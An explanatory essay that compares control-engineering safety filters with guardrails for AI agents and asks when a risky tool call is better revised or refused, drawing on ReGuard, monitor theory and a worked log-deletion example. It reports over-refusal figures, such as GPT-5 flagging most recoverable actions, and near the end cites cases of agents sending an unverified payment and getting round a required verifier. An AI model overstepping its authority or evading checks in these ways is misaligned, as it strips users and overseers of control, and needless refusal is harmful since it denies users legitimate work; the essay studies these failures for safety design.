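# Revising a Risky Action or Refusing It: How Cautious AI Agents Should Respond

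## What a safety filter does, and the same choice for a software agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by making tool calls over many steps. A tool call is one action, such as running a command, sending an email or making a payment, together with its arguments, like the path of the file to delete or the sum to pay. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. For a command shell or a text editor, that other code is the developer's own application, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. A program can therefore inspect each call after the model requests it and before it runs.

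Control engineers have worked on the same gap in physical machines for decades. The controller that flies an aircraft or steers a robot may be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human, and engineers cannot verify any of these as thoroughly as they can a simple controller. So they put a safety filter between the controller and the machine. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines this as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The machine then continues its task. AI agents more often have guardrails, which are separate models or programs that check an agent's inputs or actions. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) observes that guardrails usually just block whatever they flag instead of modifying it.

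In May 2016, a safety filter rescued an F-16 student pilot who had passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, software that had reached the jets less than two years before, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, opens with this rescue. The system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to an undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

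*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists three parts of any safety filter, and the F-16 system has all three. The monitor checks whether the proposed action preserves safety. On the F-16, it projects the path of a recovery and compares that path with the terrain. The fallback is the action or policy the filter can use when the proposed action is unsafe, which on the F-16 is the roll and pull-up. The intervention scheme determines what the machine does once the monitor flags an action.

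A safe set contains only states from which some sequence of actions still avoids failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but its state is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash. Hsu and colleagues point out that finding a safe set is easy, because a robot that never moves never collides. Such a robot is useless, however, so engineers want the largest safe set they can get, which lets the filter leave the controller as much freedom as possible.

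### The standard formula, and a robot near a wall

The most common way to write such a filter starts from a safety margin h, a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Let r be the action that the controller requests. At each moment the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − r‖² over the available actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The filter picks the action u with the smallest squared distance to the request, among those that keep the margin h from shrinking faster than αh. If this condition can always be met, control engineers call h a control barrier function. The general theory allows replacing αh with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero, but a constant α is a common choice, and the filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) use it. The formula is a precise version of minimal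 intervention, the rule that a filter should change an action only when safety requires it, and then as little as possible.

A robot is 4 m from a wall, and its controller requests 3 m/s straight towards it. Let h be the distance to the wall, u the robot's speed towards it, and α 0.5 per second. The distance shrinks at speed u, so dh/dt = −u, and the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes −u ≥ −0.5 × 4, which means u ≤ 2 m/s. The filter sends the wheels 2 m/s, the permitted speed closest to the request, whereas a refusal would send 0. At 10 m from the wall, the limit is 5 m/s, so the request for 3 m/s passes unchanged.

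That last property is general. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics* (Matias and Silvestre, 2026) gives the solution for a machine with no limits on its controls. The filtered action is the request plus a correction, which is zero whenever the request already satisfies the condition. The robot's request would shrink the margin by 3 m/s, but the condition allows only 2 m/s, so the correction removes exactly the extra 1 m/s.

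Because the condition holds at every instant, the speed limit tightens as the robot approaches the wall. A robot that starts 10 m away drives at its full 3 m/s until it is 6 m from the wall. From there, its speed in metres per second is half its distance in metres, so it comes within 1 m after another 3.6 seconds and keeps getting closer without ever touching the wall. The guarantee holds because at h = 0 the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so the margin cannot shrink any further.

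Two filters can both intervene as little as possible and still differ a great deal in how cautious they are, because the designer chooses the condition each one enforces. With α at 0.25, the robot at 4 m is allowed only 1 m/s. With α at 2, the same request passes, and the filter does nothing until the wall is 1.5 m away. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, treat this constant as an adjustable setting for industrial machines. In their discrete-time version, one end of the range gives a filter that acts only to stop the machine from crossing the boundary. The other end gives early, gentle corrections, which they recommend where sensors are noisy or actuators are slow.

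The example also assumes, unrealistically, that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s every second. By Hobbs and colleagues' calculation, the highest safe speed at a distance d is then √(2d), or about 2.8 m/s at 4 m. A robot already moving at 3 m/s there is in the same position as the car near the wall. A usable h has to account for speed as well as distance, and finding one for a complicated machine takes most of the effort. Wang and colleagues call this much more challenging than building the filter afterwards, and say that no universal recipe exists.

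### Picking the closest safe action or switching to a fallback

The F-16's filter leaves the pilot's commands alone until a collision is imminent, then replaces them entirely with one manoeuvre, without solving a minimisation problem. Most existing filters either replace the action in this way or project it onto the set of safe actions, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026).

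Switching is in principle the less restrictive design, because it does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, but there it can turn on and off repeatedly. Suppose the robot with the weak brakes has a switching filter and drives from 10 m at 3 m/s. The filter does nothing until 4.5 m, the shortest distance in which the robot can still stop, and then applies the brakes fully. A moment later the robot is slow enough to be safe again, so the controller regains control and requests 3 m/s, and the brakes come on again. Engineers call this chatter, and Hobbs and colleagues note that it wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to latch the fallback, so that it stays in charge until some release condition holds. The F-16 system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A filter that picks the closest safe action avoids most of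 the chatter by correcting earlier and more smoothly, which is why *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the method, describes its corrections as minimally invasive. However, a machine with this kind of filter can get stuck between its goal and an obstacle.

A fixed fallback has practical advantages. Engineers can verify one simple manoeuvre in advance, and people trust what they recognise. F-16 pilots took to the roll and pull-up partly because it matched their own training. Switching to a fallback also requires no measure of distance between actions. Such a measure is obvious for speeds but not for tool calls, which may be why proposals to bring safety filters to AI have tended to use a switch. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed a switch for AI systems that interact with people. The guardrail of Pandya and colleagues also uses one. It passes the agent's action when a monitor predicts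 that safety can still hold afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an action from a fallback policy that they trained for safety alone.

All of this assumes that someone has already worked out a safe set, and the standard numerical method for computing the largest one handles at most about six continuous state variables, as Hsu and colleagues estimate. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by searching for a safe continuation while the machine runs. The version in *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) uses a model of the machine to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The plan must respect every limit along the way and end in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. The filter chooses a plan whose first step is as close as possible to the requested action, carries out only that step, and then plans again. If a safe plan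 begins with exactly the requested action, the request passes unchanged. Say the robot is 4 m from the wall, moving at 3 m/s, with stronger brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second. Holding its speed for another half-second brings it to 2.5 m, and stopping from 3 m/s takes 2.25 m, so the filter lets the request through. Half a second later, the same request would leave only 1 m, which is too little to stop in, so the robot has to start braking. It can do so because the previous plan already included the braking.

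The method fails if the model is wrong or something unexpected pushes the machine into a state from which no plan exists. The problem then has no solution, so the filter returns no safe action. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery procedure, a second optimisation that allows violations of the limits but penalises them, and steers the machine back to where ordinary planning works.

### Deleting a log directory

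Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a shared server. The agent finds that one log directory takes up most of the disk and proposes a command that deletes the whole directory. This would free the space, but several teams use the server, some of the logs are from this week, and somebody may need them to trace a fault or answer an auditor. The deletion is permanent unless a backup exists, and the agent has not checked for one.

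There are at least seven things that could happen next.

| Response | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Allow | The command runs as proposed. |
| Narrow | The agent deletes only compressed logs that are more than 30 days old and belong to the user's own service. |
| Ask | The agent shows the user the command and waits for an answer before running it. |
| Work on a copy | The agent copies the directory to other storage and tries its clean-up there; the original stays until the user accepts the result. |
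| Block and continue | The command does not run. The agent receives an error and looks for space elsewhere, for instance in old package caches. |
| Refuse | The agent declines to clear the disk and says so. |
| Halt | The agent's run ends, whether or not it has freed any space. |

An agent revises when it replaces a risky tool call with a safer one that still serves the user's request. Narrowing the call, working on a copy and asking the user are all ways to do this. Asking counts because the agent's next action is the question instead of the deletion, and the task stays open. Blocking prevents one tool call from running, though the task may continue. An agent refuses when it declines the request or the task and says so.

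Narrowing corresponds to the robot moving at 2 m/s, and blocking or refusing corresponds to 0 m/s. A switching filter would also have a counterpart, such as a fixed routine that lists the largest files with their owners and deletes nothing. Speeds lie on a line, so "closest" has a definite meaning for them. It is far from clear that one deletion can be closer to another in the same sense, which is an important limitation of the comparison.

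*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates filters that preserve a self-driving car's task from fail-safe supervision, which ends it. Under fail-safe supervision, the car must reach a state of minimal risk within a finite time and stay safe until it gets there. A software agent that simply halts doesn't move to a safe state first, so it might leave a service switched off that it meant to restart.

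Applying the safety margin to a software agent also requires a definition of failure. Pandya and colleagues define it by outcomes in the world rather than by the text of the agent's output. For an agent that shops on a user's behalf, failure might be a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, and the margin is how far the balance exceeds that amount. On the server, failure could be the loss of a needed record. It could also be a full disk that brings down every service on the machine, in which case doing nothing is not safe either. Pandya and colleagues report experiments in which correcting the agent's action did better than blocking it.

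### Over-refusal, and where the response comes from

If the directory holds only old debugging output that nobody will read, deleting it is harmless, and a guardrail that blocks the deletion makes a mistake. Refusing or blocking a harmless action is called over-refusal. A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. A stricter threshold generally lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the directory contains, so a guardrail that reads only the command cannot get both cases right.

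How much over-refusal is tolerable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter jets. Lift doors that reopen for no reason are a small annoyance, since people can nearly always take the stairs, so designers accept false alarms to make sure the doors never close on anyone. On the F-16, an unnecessary pull-up interrupts the mission, and one pilot indicated that a single one would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and so lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. To measure what pilots would tolerate, a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

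When a filter revises actions instead of blocking them, counting false alarms understates how much it interferes with the task. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring the size of each change as well as the number of interventions. An agent that cuts the deletion down to three tiny files leaves the disk full, but its false positive rate looks excellent because it refused nothing.

Any of the cautious responses in the table can come from a guardrail outside the agent or from a habit the agent learned in training. The guardrail checks each request before it runs, and it doesn't have to depend on how the agent works. Pandya and colleagues put the same guardrail around several language models without access to their weights, much as the F-16 system works for any pilot. The trained habit acts earlier, while the agent is still choosing what to do. The agent considers deleting the directory, but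 makes a narrower call or asks the user a question instead.

A guardrail can work together with an agent that narrows its own plan. Hsu and colleagues review robot controllers whose designers trained them to account for the filter. In one case, the designers added the filter's safety value to the reward, and that controller triggered fewer interventions. A guardrail receives the original command and can log it next to the replacement for anyone who later wants to know what happened on the server, but an agent that narrows its own plan may never issue the original command.

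## The case for correcting the action

One argument for correcting a risky action instead of refusing it is that doing nothing can also cause harm. Pandya and colleagues argue against guardrails that only refuse, using the example of an agent steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed. If the agent declines to give a command, the car hits the obstacle. On this view, doing nothing is one of the agent's possible actions, and a guardrail has to predict its consequences like those of any other. Roboticists tend to take this for granted. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note that "taking no action" usually counts as an ordinary command, most often a row of zeros.

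On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests created a backlog, and the delays in some cases added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

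Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. When it paused the service, it directed the cars to pull over and park, which is a fallback in the control engineer's sense.

How much of this applies to software depends on whether things get worse while the agent waits. An unsent email does no damage, and a log directory will still be there in an hour. But if an agent stops after moving half of a customer database to a new server, the customer records are left split across two systems.

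A broader version of the argument counts failing to help as a harm in itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have, holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that too much caution is as real a risk as harmfulness. This is a reason to finish the task where possible, but a weaker reason to correct an action instead of blocking it, since an agent can often try something else after a block.

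Pandya and colleagues also object that a guardrail that only detects danger leaves open what to do next. Some newer guardrails still have this problem. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts hazards that build up over many steps, but it can respond only by holding or blocking the action. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) object that existing defences may block an unsafe action without helping the agent recover. Some guardrails for office and web tasks, such as the one in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), now prompt the agent to revise its plan.

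### How ReGuard decides when to step in

Pandya and colleagues call their guardrail ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail". It starts from the failure margin, written ℓ here. Since an agent can have a positive margin and no way left to avoid failure, like the car two feet from the wall, ReGuard estimates a safety value function. This gives the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on:

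V = max over policies of (min over future times of ℓ)

Each policy the agent could follow has a lowest point that the margin ever reaches, and V is the highest of these. If V is negative, every policy leads to failure.

The robot from the previous section is 4 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s. With the weak brakes it needs 4.5 m to stop, so V is −0.5 m. With the strong brakes it needs 2.25 m, so V is 1.75 m. The failure margin is 4 m in both cases.

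The same idea gives each action a value Q, the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes that action now and does its best afterwards. When the robot with the strong brakes first tries to hold 3 m/s for another half-second, it would still have 0.25 m to spare after braking, so Q is 0.25 m and the action passes. Half a second later, the same action has a Q of −1.25 m, so the guardrail intervenes. Braking immediately at that point still has a Q of 0.25 m.

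ReGuard's switch thus allows any action with a positive Q and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. The same function serves as both monitor and fallback. As the monitor, it checks whether recovery will still be possible after the action, which is what matters for the fallback.

Nobody can compute Q exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions in a simulator and adjusts to the results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model with about a billion parameters. The model reads a text description of the situation, and its scores for the possible next words serve as the Q values. Training pushes each score towards this target:

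Q = (1 − γ)ℓ′ + γ · min(ℓ′, best Q available at the next step)

Here ℓ′ is the margin just after the action. With γ set at 0.99, the target is almost entirely the smaller of ℓ′ and the best value the agent can still reach. Without the small extra weight on ℓ′, standard learning algorithms have no guarantee of settling on an answer.

### Driving and shopping

In the main test, the model steers a simulated car past two fixed obstacles. Every half-second it reads the car's position, its heading and its distances to the obstacles and the road's edges, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether to go right, straight or left. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and has no brakes. Pandya and colleagues chose driving because they could compute a near-ideal filter for it, with privileged access to the car's true state, and compare ReGuard with that filter. They don't propose that language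 models should drive cars.

The table gives results for each system driving by itself, with no other agent to guard. Some drives neither reached the goal nor failed.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with privileged information | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
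| GPT-5, prompted without training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted without training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes close to the privileged filter using only text. Its gap to GPT-5 is harder to interpret because ReGuard was trained for 66 hours on this track, whereas GPT-5 had only a prompt and ran at the minimal reasoning setting. GPT-5's 39.5% is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do with more reasoning. ReGuard's training objective for driving also rewarded both avoiding failure and reaching the far end of the track. Its fallback can therefore drive competently by itself, whereas training it only to avoid obstacles would have given it no incentive to head for the goal.

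ReGuard was much weaker at recognising danger than at steering away from it. Pandya and colleagues count "safe" as the positive answer, so the true negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches. ReGuard's rate was 0.56. It let through the other 44%, from which its own fallback could not recover, because it overestimated how good that fallback was. It flagged only about 1% of the actions after which the best available policy could still have kept the car safe. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction and flagged 94% of them, which would be severe over-refusal in a guardrail.

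The shopping test comes closer to what software agents do. On a simulated shopping site, the model has an over-budget cart of up to ten items and must bring the total under $50 by removing at most five of them before checkout. Removing items at random fails because the model has to predict that the expensive ones will still be in the cart after its five removals.

ReGuard succeeded on seven of only eight starting carts (87.5%), against five (62.5%) for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded on seven, without this training. Pandya and colleagues suggest that for tasks well represented on the web, a large model may already be able to recover. If so, the strongest agents might need only a reliable signal that they are in trouble, rather than a separately trained fallback.

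The margin in this test is the budget minus the cart total, so it doesn't measure whether the cart contains what the user wanted. A model that removes the one item the user came for scores as well as one that keeps it. Correcting actions for safety alone generally carries this risk, which is greater in shopping than in driving, where nearly everyone shares the goal of reaching a destination.

### Why stopping prevented crashes but did not help cars arrive

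Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a guardrail for three open language models as they drove. It took control only when its monitor predicted failure. They compared it with a guardrail modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta. They trained this second guardrail on 200,000 examples from the driving task to predict whether the next step would end in a crash. It has no fallback, so the simulation stops when it flags an action.

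ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but the models succeeded no more often with it than with no guardrail.

The two results are consistent because a stopped drive counts as neither a crash nor an arrival. If an unguarded model would arrive in 30 of 100 drives and crash in the other 70 (invented numbers), a perfect stop-only guardrail would prevent all 70 crashes, but still only 30 cars would arrive. Only a guardrail that turns some of the crashes into arrivals can raise the success rate. Pandya and colleagues add that the low failure rate is an artefact, because a real car cannot vanish from the road just before impact.

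Giving the stop-only guardrail a fallback barely helped, because its monitor checked only one step ahead and so switched to the fallback too late. The fallback was the policy trained to copy the privileged filter. By itself, that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of drives, more often than ReGuard.

The geometry of the track shows how late a one-step monitor raises the alarm. Each decision covers 5 m of travel, the car's turning radius is 12 m, and the obstacles are 20 m across. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle has to start its tightest turn at least 8.4 m from the edge to get round it. At 9 m the car can still turn in time, but going straight for one more step would bring it to 4 m, where a crash is unavoidable. Even a perfect one-step monitor would allow that step, because the next 5 m are clear, and would raise the alarm only at 4 m, when no fallback could prevent the crash.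 A monitor built on Q would flag the action at 9 m, because it checks whether the car can still get round the obstacle afterwards.

I think this is the most useful result in the paper for anyone designing a guardrail for tool calls.

The same timing problem arises with software. An agent might delete the only backup and then start a risky upgrade. If a guardrail stops the upgrade halfway through, there is no backup to restore from.

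In a further driving test, the guardrail could only give advice. A language model playing a human driver controlled the car, and ReGuard sent it a sentence whenever the driver's intended move looked unsafe. The share of drives that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When Pandya and colleagues told the simulated driver to heed only urgent-sounding advice, ReGuard's messages stressed the danger and put the recommended move in capitals, and the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard had the correct move in its prompt, so the test measured persuasion, not judgement. It also intervened in more than 60% of steps, which is high for a filter meant to interfere as little as possible.

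All of this evidence comes from simulators, and ReGuard needs one that reliably reports whether an action led to harm. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car on a track, but one for a shared server would have to include which team will need which log next month. Each guardrail also learns one fixed safety rule, so a user who defines failure differently needs a new guardrail, and no guardrail is formally guaranteed to work. Finally, the driving agents it guarded were small and drove badly, which left plenty of room for improvement. It is unclear how much a billion-parameter guardrail could help a much stronger agent.

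### Masking, replacing or projecting

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already compared ways of correcting unsafe actions, though for agents that were still learning. Krasowski and colleagues sorted the methods into three families. Masking removes unsafe actions from the options before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either a fixed failsafe or a random safe action. Projection swaps the unsafe action for the closest safe one, as in the standard filter formula.

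They tested all three methods on balancing a pendulum and on keeping a simulated drone hovering, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Every method kept the system safe throughout, while the unfiltered learners still committed safety violations after training had settled. On the drone, the harder task, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection.

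Projection, the method closest to minimal intervention, did poorly enough that Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless an engineer already has the formula in place. Small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation problem without a solution. It also puts the machine on the edge of what is safe, so hardly any safe actions remain after a few unsafe requests in a row.

This doesn't establish a ranking for software agents. A random safe action helps a drone that is learning to hover, partly because it makes the drone try new things, but a random harmless command does nothing for a user whose disk is full. A lesson that applies more broadly is that the smallest change to an action isn't always the best, since it can leave the agent with few options at the next step.

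*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains another weakness of projection. When the limit is 2 m/s, requests for 3 m/s and for 30 m/s both become 2 m/s and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 3 m/s was much closer to the limit. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. It helped in most of their tests, although too large a penalty made one pendulum controller much worse. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that a simple penalty for triggering the filter improved performance.

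### Whether filtering costs performance in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not hold a learning agent back, though many researchers had assumed it must. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An agent trained with such a filter never fails during training. If its score comes within any small amount ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then with the same filter in place it also scores within ε of the best policy that never fails in the real environment.

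The proof works because the filter always carries out a safe action, and the agent can get any safe action by requesting it. An agent that can request anything with the filter in place therefore has the same options as one limited to safe actions without it, so the best achievable score is the same.

The conditions are demanding. The filter must be perfect, every training run must start inside the safe set, the world's rules and the filter must stay fixed, and the same filter must stay on after training. The result also covers only where learning ends up, not how long it takes, so it is compatible with the difficulties that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

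The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. If standing still is always safe, a filter that replaces every unsafe request with standing still also meets the definition, and an agent trained behind it loses nothing in the long run. The theorem therefore supports filters that interfere only when they must, but it supports correcting over blocking only where blocking is itself unsafe. It also doesn't cover an agent whose filter is added only after training, as was the case for the language models that ReGuard guarded. Such an agent may keep making the same unsafe request, in which case the filter's response matters a great deal.

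Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. They could not compute a perfect filter for a car with at least 40 sensor readings, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. The version that simulated each action before allowing it had no violations in five training runs of each task. It matched the final scores of unfiltered learning on the first task and beat them on the second, where it also learned faster because it spent less time hitting the wall.

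That filter allowed an action only if the simulation showed that its fallback could then stop the car. This works because a stopped car is always safe on a course where nothing else moves, but the car in the ReGuard tests could not stop.

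## The case for refusing or stopping

Much software work resembles Oh and colleagues' driving course, where stopping was always safe. In those cases refusing is far easier than revising, because an agent or guardrail only has to recognise that the proposed action is wrong. To revise the action, it must also find an alternative and establish that the alternative is safe, which ReGuard had to learn to do in a simulator.

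Suppose the shared server has a guardrail that blocks the deletion of any file owned by another team. When the agent tries to delete the log directory, the guardrail blocks the command and records it with the rule it broke. An administrator can predict this outcome from the rule and check it later in one line of the record. The user keeps every option, including asking the other teams for permission. If the agent instead deletes only the logs more than 30 days old, an auditor has to work out where the 30 days came from and whether the agent applied the limit correctly. The agent has also decided how long to keep records, a choice the user may have wanted to make.

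Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short Python checks on tool-call arguments and database state. The checks could raise task success, because an unnoticed forbidden change can corrupt the database and make the task impossible to complete.

### Fail-safe defaults

Security engineers have long preferred to deny anything not explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this principle fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, quotes their reasoning about what happens when a designer makes a mistake.

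Suppose an administrator lists the directories from which an agent may delete files, but forgets one. The guardrail refuses a legitimate request, the user complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the administrator instead lists the protected directories and forgets one, the agent can delete its contents, and the loss may go unnoticed until an auditor asks for the files. A faulty rule for revising commands also tends to go unnoticed, because the command runs, the task looks finished, and nobody has a reason to complain.

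Massacci objects that the principle assumes denying access leaves a system in a safe state. That holds when people only want to read information, but software now also controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, a network attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The heaters rebooted to restore the connection, but the attack was still going on, so they kept rebooting until the heating shut down. AI agents make both kinds of request when they call tools, such as reading a file or restarting a stopped server.

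### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a guardrail can guarantee if it can only stop a program. The guardrail is a monitor that checks each action before it happens and terminates the program if the action would break the policy. To enforce a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, for example, the monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. If a program tries to send, read and send again, the monitor allows the first message and the read, then halts the program before the second message.

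Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and once a sequence of actions has violated it, no later action can repair the violation. Because the monitor cannot predict the program's later actions, and the program might stop at any moment, it cannot allow a violation for the program to repair later.

This rules out guarantees that something good will eventually happen. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. Once the seller has taken the money, a monitor can block every action except providing the service. But it can't guarantee that the customer gets the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

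Even some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the program. A policy might require that nobody wait more than ten seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing.

The theory also supports refusing for two reasons. First, additional refusals never break a safety property, because the property only forbids things. Second, several halting monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their policies. Guardrails that revise are harder to combine. For example, one might redirect an email with an attachment to an approved recipient when a second guardrail forbids sending that recipient attachments. The drawback of refusing, as Schneider notes, is that a policy stricter than intended may forbid harmless behaviour, and the strictest policy allows nothing.

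Schneider grants that termination "might seem draconian" and considers a milder monitor that signals that a step is forbidden and lets the program try another. This option doesn't change which policies monitors can enforce. An agent's guardrail can therefore often block one call and let the task continue without giving up any protection.

### What dropping and adding actions makes possible

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) replied that a monitor can do more than stop a program. They compared four kinds of monitor. To show how these differ, they give the example of a program that acquires a resource, uses it twice and releases it, under a policy that allows only one use before the release.

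| Monitor | What it can do | What actually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | acquire, use |
| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop single actions | acquire, use, release |
| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | acquire, use, release |
| Edit automaton | Halt, drop or add actions | acquire, use, release |

The truncation automaton, the kind Schneider studied, halts the program at the second use, so the program never releases the resource. If the resource is a lock on a database, nobody else can write to the database. The suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the program continue to the release. This works because the example assumes that every program eventually releases what it acquires. The insertion automaton works without this assumption, since it adds the release itself and then halts.

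An edit automaton can enforce any policy on programs that eventually end. It holds back actions until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then carries out everything it was holding. In a shop, it could hold back "take three apples" until the customer pays for three, then perform both actions together. In a later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the theory to programs that may run forever. Edit automata can't enforce every policy on those programs, but they can enforce every safety property and some policies that no halting monitor can.

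A guardrail that revises is not necessarily stronger than one that refuses. The strongest result for revising depends on waiting, and agents leave little room for that because they read the result of each tool call before choosing the next. If the guardrail holds a call back, the agent has no result to read.

Ligatti and colleagues cover this case with a stricter definition of enforcement, meant for programs that need an answer before they can continue. Under this definition, the monitor must pass each action of a valid sequence before it processes the next one. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the same policies, the safety properties, so the ability to drop and add actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any more policies.

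Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reaches a similar result for agents whose actions are irreversible. One example is the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton enforces it by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A guardrail that must decide before each payment whether to allow it cannot do this, because the confirmation may never come if it allows the payment, and blocking the payment also interferes with agents that would have confirmed. Letting the guardrail substitute a different action doesn't expand the set of policies it can enforce, but can allow more useful work if the substitute is always safe.

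On this account, revising irreversible calls makes the agent more useful but adds no protection. Ray's result assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world, so it leaves out the delays and retries that blocks cause. It also assumes that the guardrail correctly judges the facts the policy depends on.

Designers of agent guardrails have nonetheless adopted the edit automaton. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses one for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Its monitor can drop calls that exceed a rate limit, strip suspicious text from a call's arguments and insert a request for the user's confirmation. But a monitor can add only actions it can perform. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an action that needs a password or secret key the monitor doesn't have.

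### When there is nothing to revise

Sometimes no change to the action would make it acceptable, because the goal itself is harmful. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who supplies a photograph and asks how to pickpocket the person in it. Shorter or less detailed instructions would still teach the user to steal. It would be a mistake for the agent to look for the version closest to the request, because that version would help the thief most.

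In other cases the goal is legitimate but the agent has no authority to carry it out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe a payment task in which the tool for verifying a transfer was missing. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged this and sent $500 anyway. Sending $50 would have limited the loss but been just as unauthorised. The agent could ask someone with the authority to approve the payment, but if nobody can approve it, the agent should refuse. Looking for another way to complete the task is risky here because the agent may work around the limit, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it used an alternative tool to avoid a required verifier.

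### How often agents fail to hold back

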